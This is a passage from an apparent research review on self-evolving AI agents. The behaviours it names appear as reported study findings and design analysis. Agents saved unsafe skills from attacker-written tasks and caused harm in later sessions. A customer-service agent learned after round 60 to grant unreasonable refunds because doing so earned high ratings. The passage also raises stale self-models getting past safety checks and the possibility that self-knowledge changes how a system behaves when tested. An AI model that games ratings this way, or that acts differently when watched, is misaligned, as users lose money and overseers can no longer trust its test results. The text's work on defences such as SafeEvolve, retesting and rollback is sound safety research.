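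Mao and colleagues ran each agent through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then tested it on three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come through the library. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Compared with agents whose libraries never changed, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. The best-performing method could therefore be a dangerous choice.

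One remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each new skill before the agent saves it. One model looks for unsafe steps, and another may delete or narrow those steps but cannot add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It withdraws a skill once the evidence of harm passes a threshold. In tests on one agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

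SafeEvolve also sometimes deleted steps that the agent needed for harmless work. A second version first tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks. If the repair fails, the program quarantines the original skill, and people can reverse the quarantine. This version reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points while keeping performance in the new session within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session by about four-fifths, while Shao and colleagues' instruction about memories cut the share of harmful requests that agents carried out by just over a third. But the two studies measured different problems. An attacker had written half of the tasks that Mao and colleagues' agents learned from, so there were specific unsafe steps to remove, whereas a lesson that merely encourages an agent to finish its work contains no such step. All the agents in the main comparison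 ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7.

### What self-modelling adds to the risk

Any system that learns one thing after another can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse, in which a system gets worse because it trains on its own output. Both can happen in a system that has no model of itself. SEAL's forgetting could come entirely from learning passages in sequence. One way to check is to run the same sequence with statements written by GPT-4.1 instead of by SEAL.

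The misevolution studies don't isolate the effect of self-modelling either. Mao and colleagues compared agents that learned with agents that didn't, and Zhao and colleagues compared lessons with other text. These comparisons show that learning from experience can make an agent less safe, but not whether the risk is greater for an agent that uses a model of its own abilities or errors than for one that learns from the same number of randomly chosen experiences.

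A better experiment would give three copies of an agent the same amount of training and compare their safety. One would select its data with a self-model, one would select at random and one would follow a fixed schedule. Researchers could also train a fourth copy on the same data that the first one chose. If the training procedure were otherwise identical, this copy would end up the same as the first. Any harm would then come from the data, and self-selection would matter because nobody had approved the data beforehand.

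*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a risk more specific to self-models. A robot may test a movement in a simulation of its own body before carrying it out. If a joint has worn down and the simulation still shows it as new, a movement that hits someone may pass the check. The paper calls this body drift and adds it to Shao and colleagues' four routes. A wrong self-model can undermine every safety check that relies on it, even if the policy hasn't changed. The same could happen if an agent used an outdated estimate of its competence to decide when to ask for help.

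### Why an agent can outgrow its tests

Once θ changes, an earlier safety test is only indirect evidence about the new agent. This is true even if the network stays the same, because new memories change the agent's input and may change how it acts. In Zhao and colleagues' study, testing the model only before it had any lessons would have missed the whole decline.

How quickly a test result goes out of date depends on how the agent changes. Absolute-Zero's gradual decline would have given some warning to anyone testing it regularly. But Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, and its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it then learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

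The researchers tested that agent every ten rounds with ten questions. A developer using the same schedule could miss a sudden change for up to ten rounds. An agent that passes all ten questions could also still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it passes 100 out of 100, that limit falls to about 3%. Self-knowledge could also affect how a system behaves when tested.

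### Logging, freezing, retesting and rollback

To find out why an agent changed, overseers need a record of what it selected, when and with what probability. They also need a copy of the data, because an entry such as "memory 4,812" is useless once the program has deleted that memory. For SEAL, this means saving every self-edit, which people could read. Mao and colleagues saved a new version of the skill library after each update and recorded which skills the agent retrieved for each task. This let them tell whether an agent had saved an unsafe skill, retrieved it and followed it. But overseers can't tell from a log how training on the data will change an agent. Absolute-Zero, for example, became less safe after training on tasks that looked harmless.

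Designers can also prevent parts of an agent from changing. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, while people fix the procedure that applies them. Designers can similarly restrict which goals an agent may practise. But freezing one part does little if the problem arises in another, as Zhao and colleagues found when they froze the weights and let the memory grow.

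Freezing the part that selects data would interrupt the feedback loop. Zweiger and colleagues mention a design where a separate teacher model writes the self-edits for a student. If the teacher never changed, people could test it once and know that the same teacher was still writing the self-edits. However, it might keep writing ones that the student no longer needed. It is better to freeze the test used to judge the agent, provided the agent can't change it or train on its questions.

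Retesting works best before a change takes effect. *STABLE* (2025) gives SEAL a gate that checks each update for forgetting, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. The gate protects only against the problems it tests for, and a model could remember every fact and still stop refusing harmful requests, so the checks must cover safety as well. Training on one self-edit and testing the result took 30 to 45 seconds in Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, even with only a few questions per passage. An agent that updates itself thousands of times a day would therefore need a shorter test for each update and a fuller one at intervals, because small changes that each pass the short test could add up to a large one.

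If a later test fails, developers can return to an earlier copy of the agent, but they need to restore its weights, memories, tools, workflow and self-model together. For example, restoring only the customer-service agent's weights would have left the memory of the refund and its high rating in place. Editing a report that an agent acts on might correct its next decision, but it wouldn't undo the training.

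Removing one bad update from the middle of a series is also difficult. Each later update was made to a model that already included the bad one, so the later updates may not work properly without it. Restoring a copy from before the mistake is safer, but the agent then loses everything useful it has learned since.

An agent restored from a saved copy still has the same rule for choosing what to learn. If it meets the same kind of customer, it may learn the same lesson again unless developers change the rule, the data or the reward. Restoring it also can't reverse what it has already done, such as paying refunds or sending private files. An agent that can take such actions therefore needs limits on them while it is learning, as well as a saved copy.
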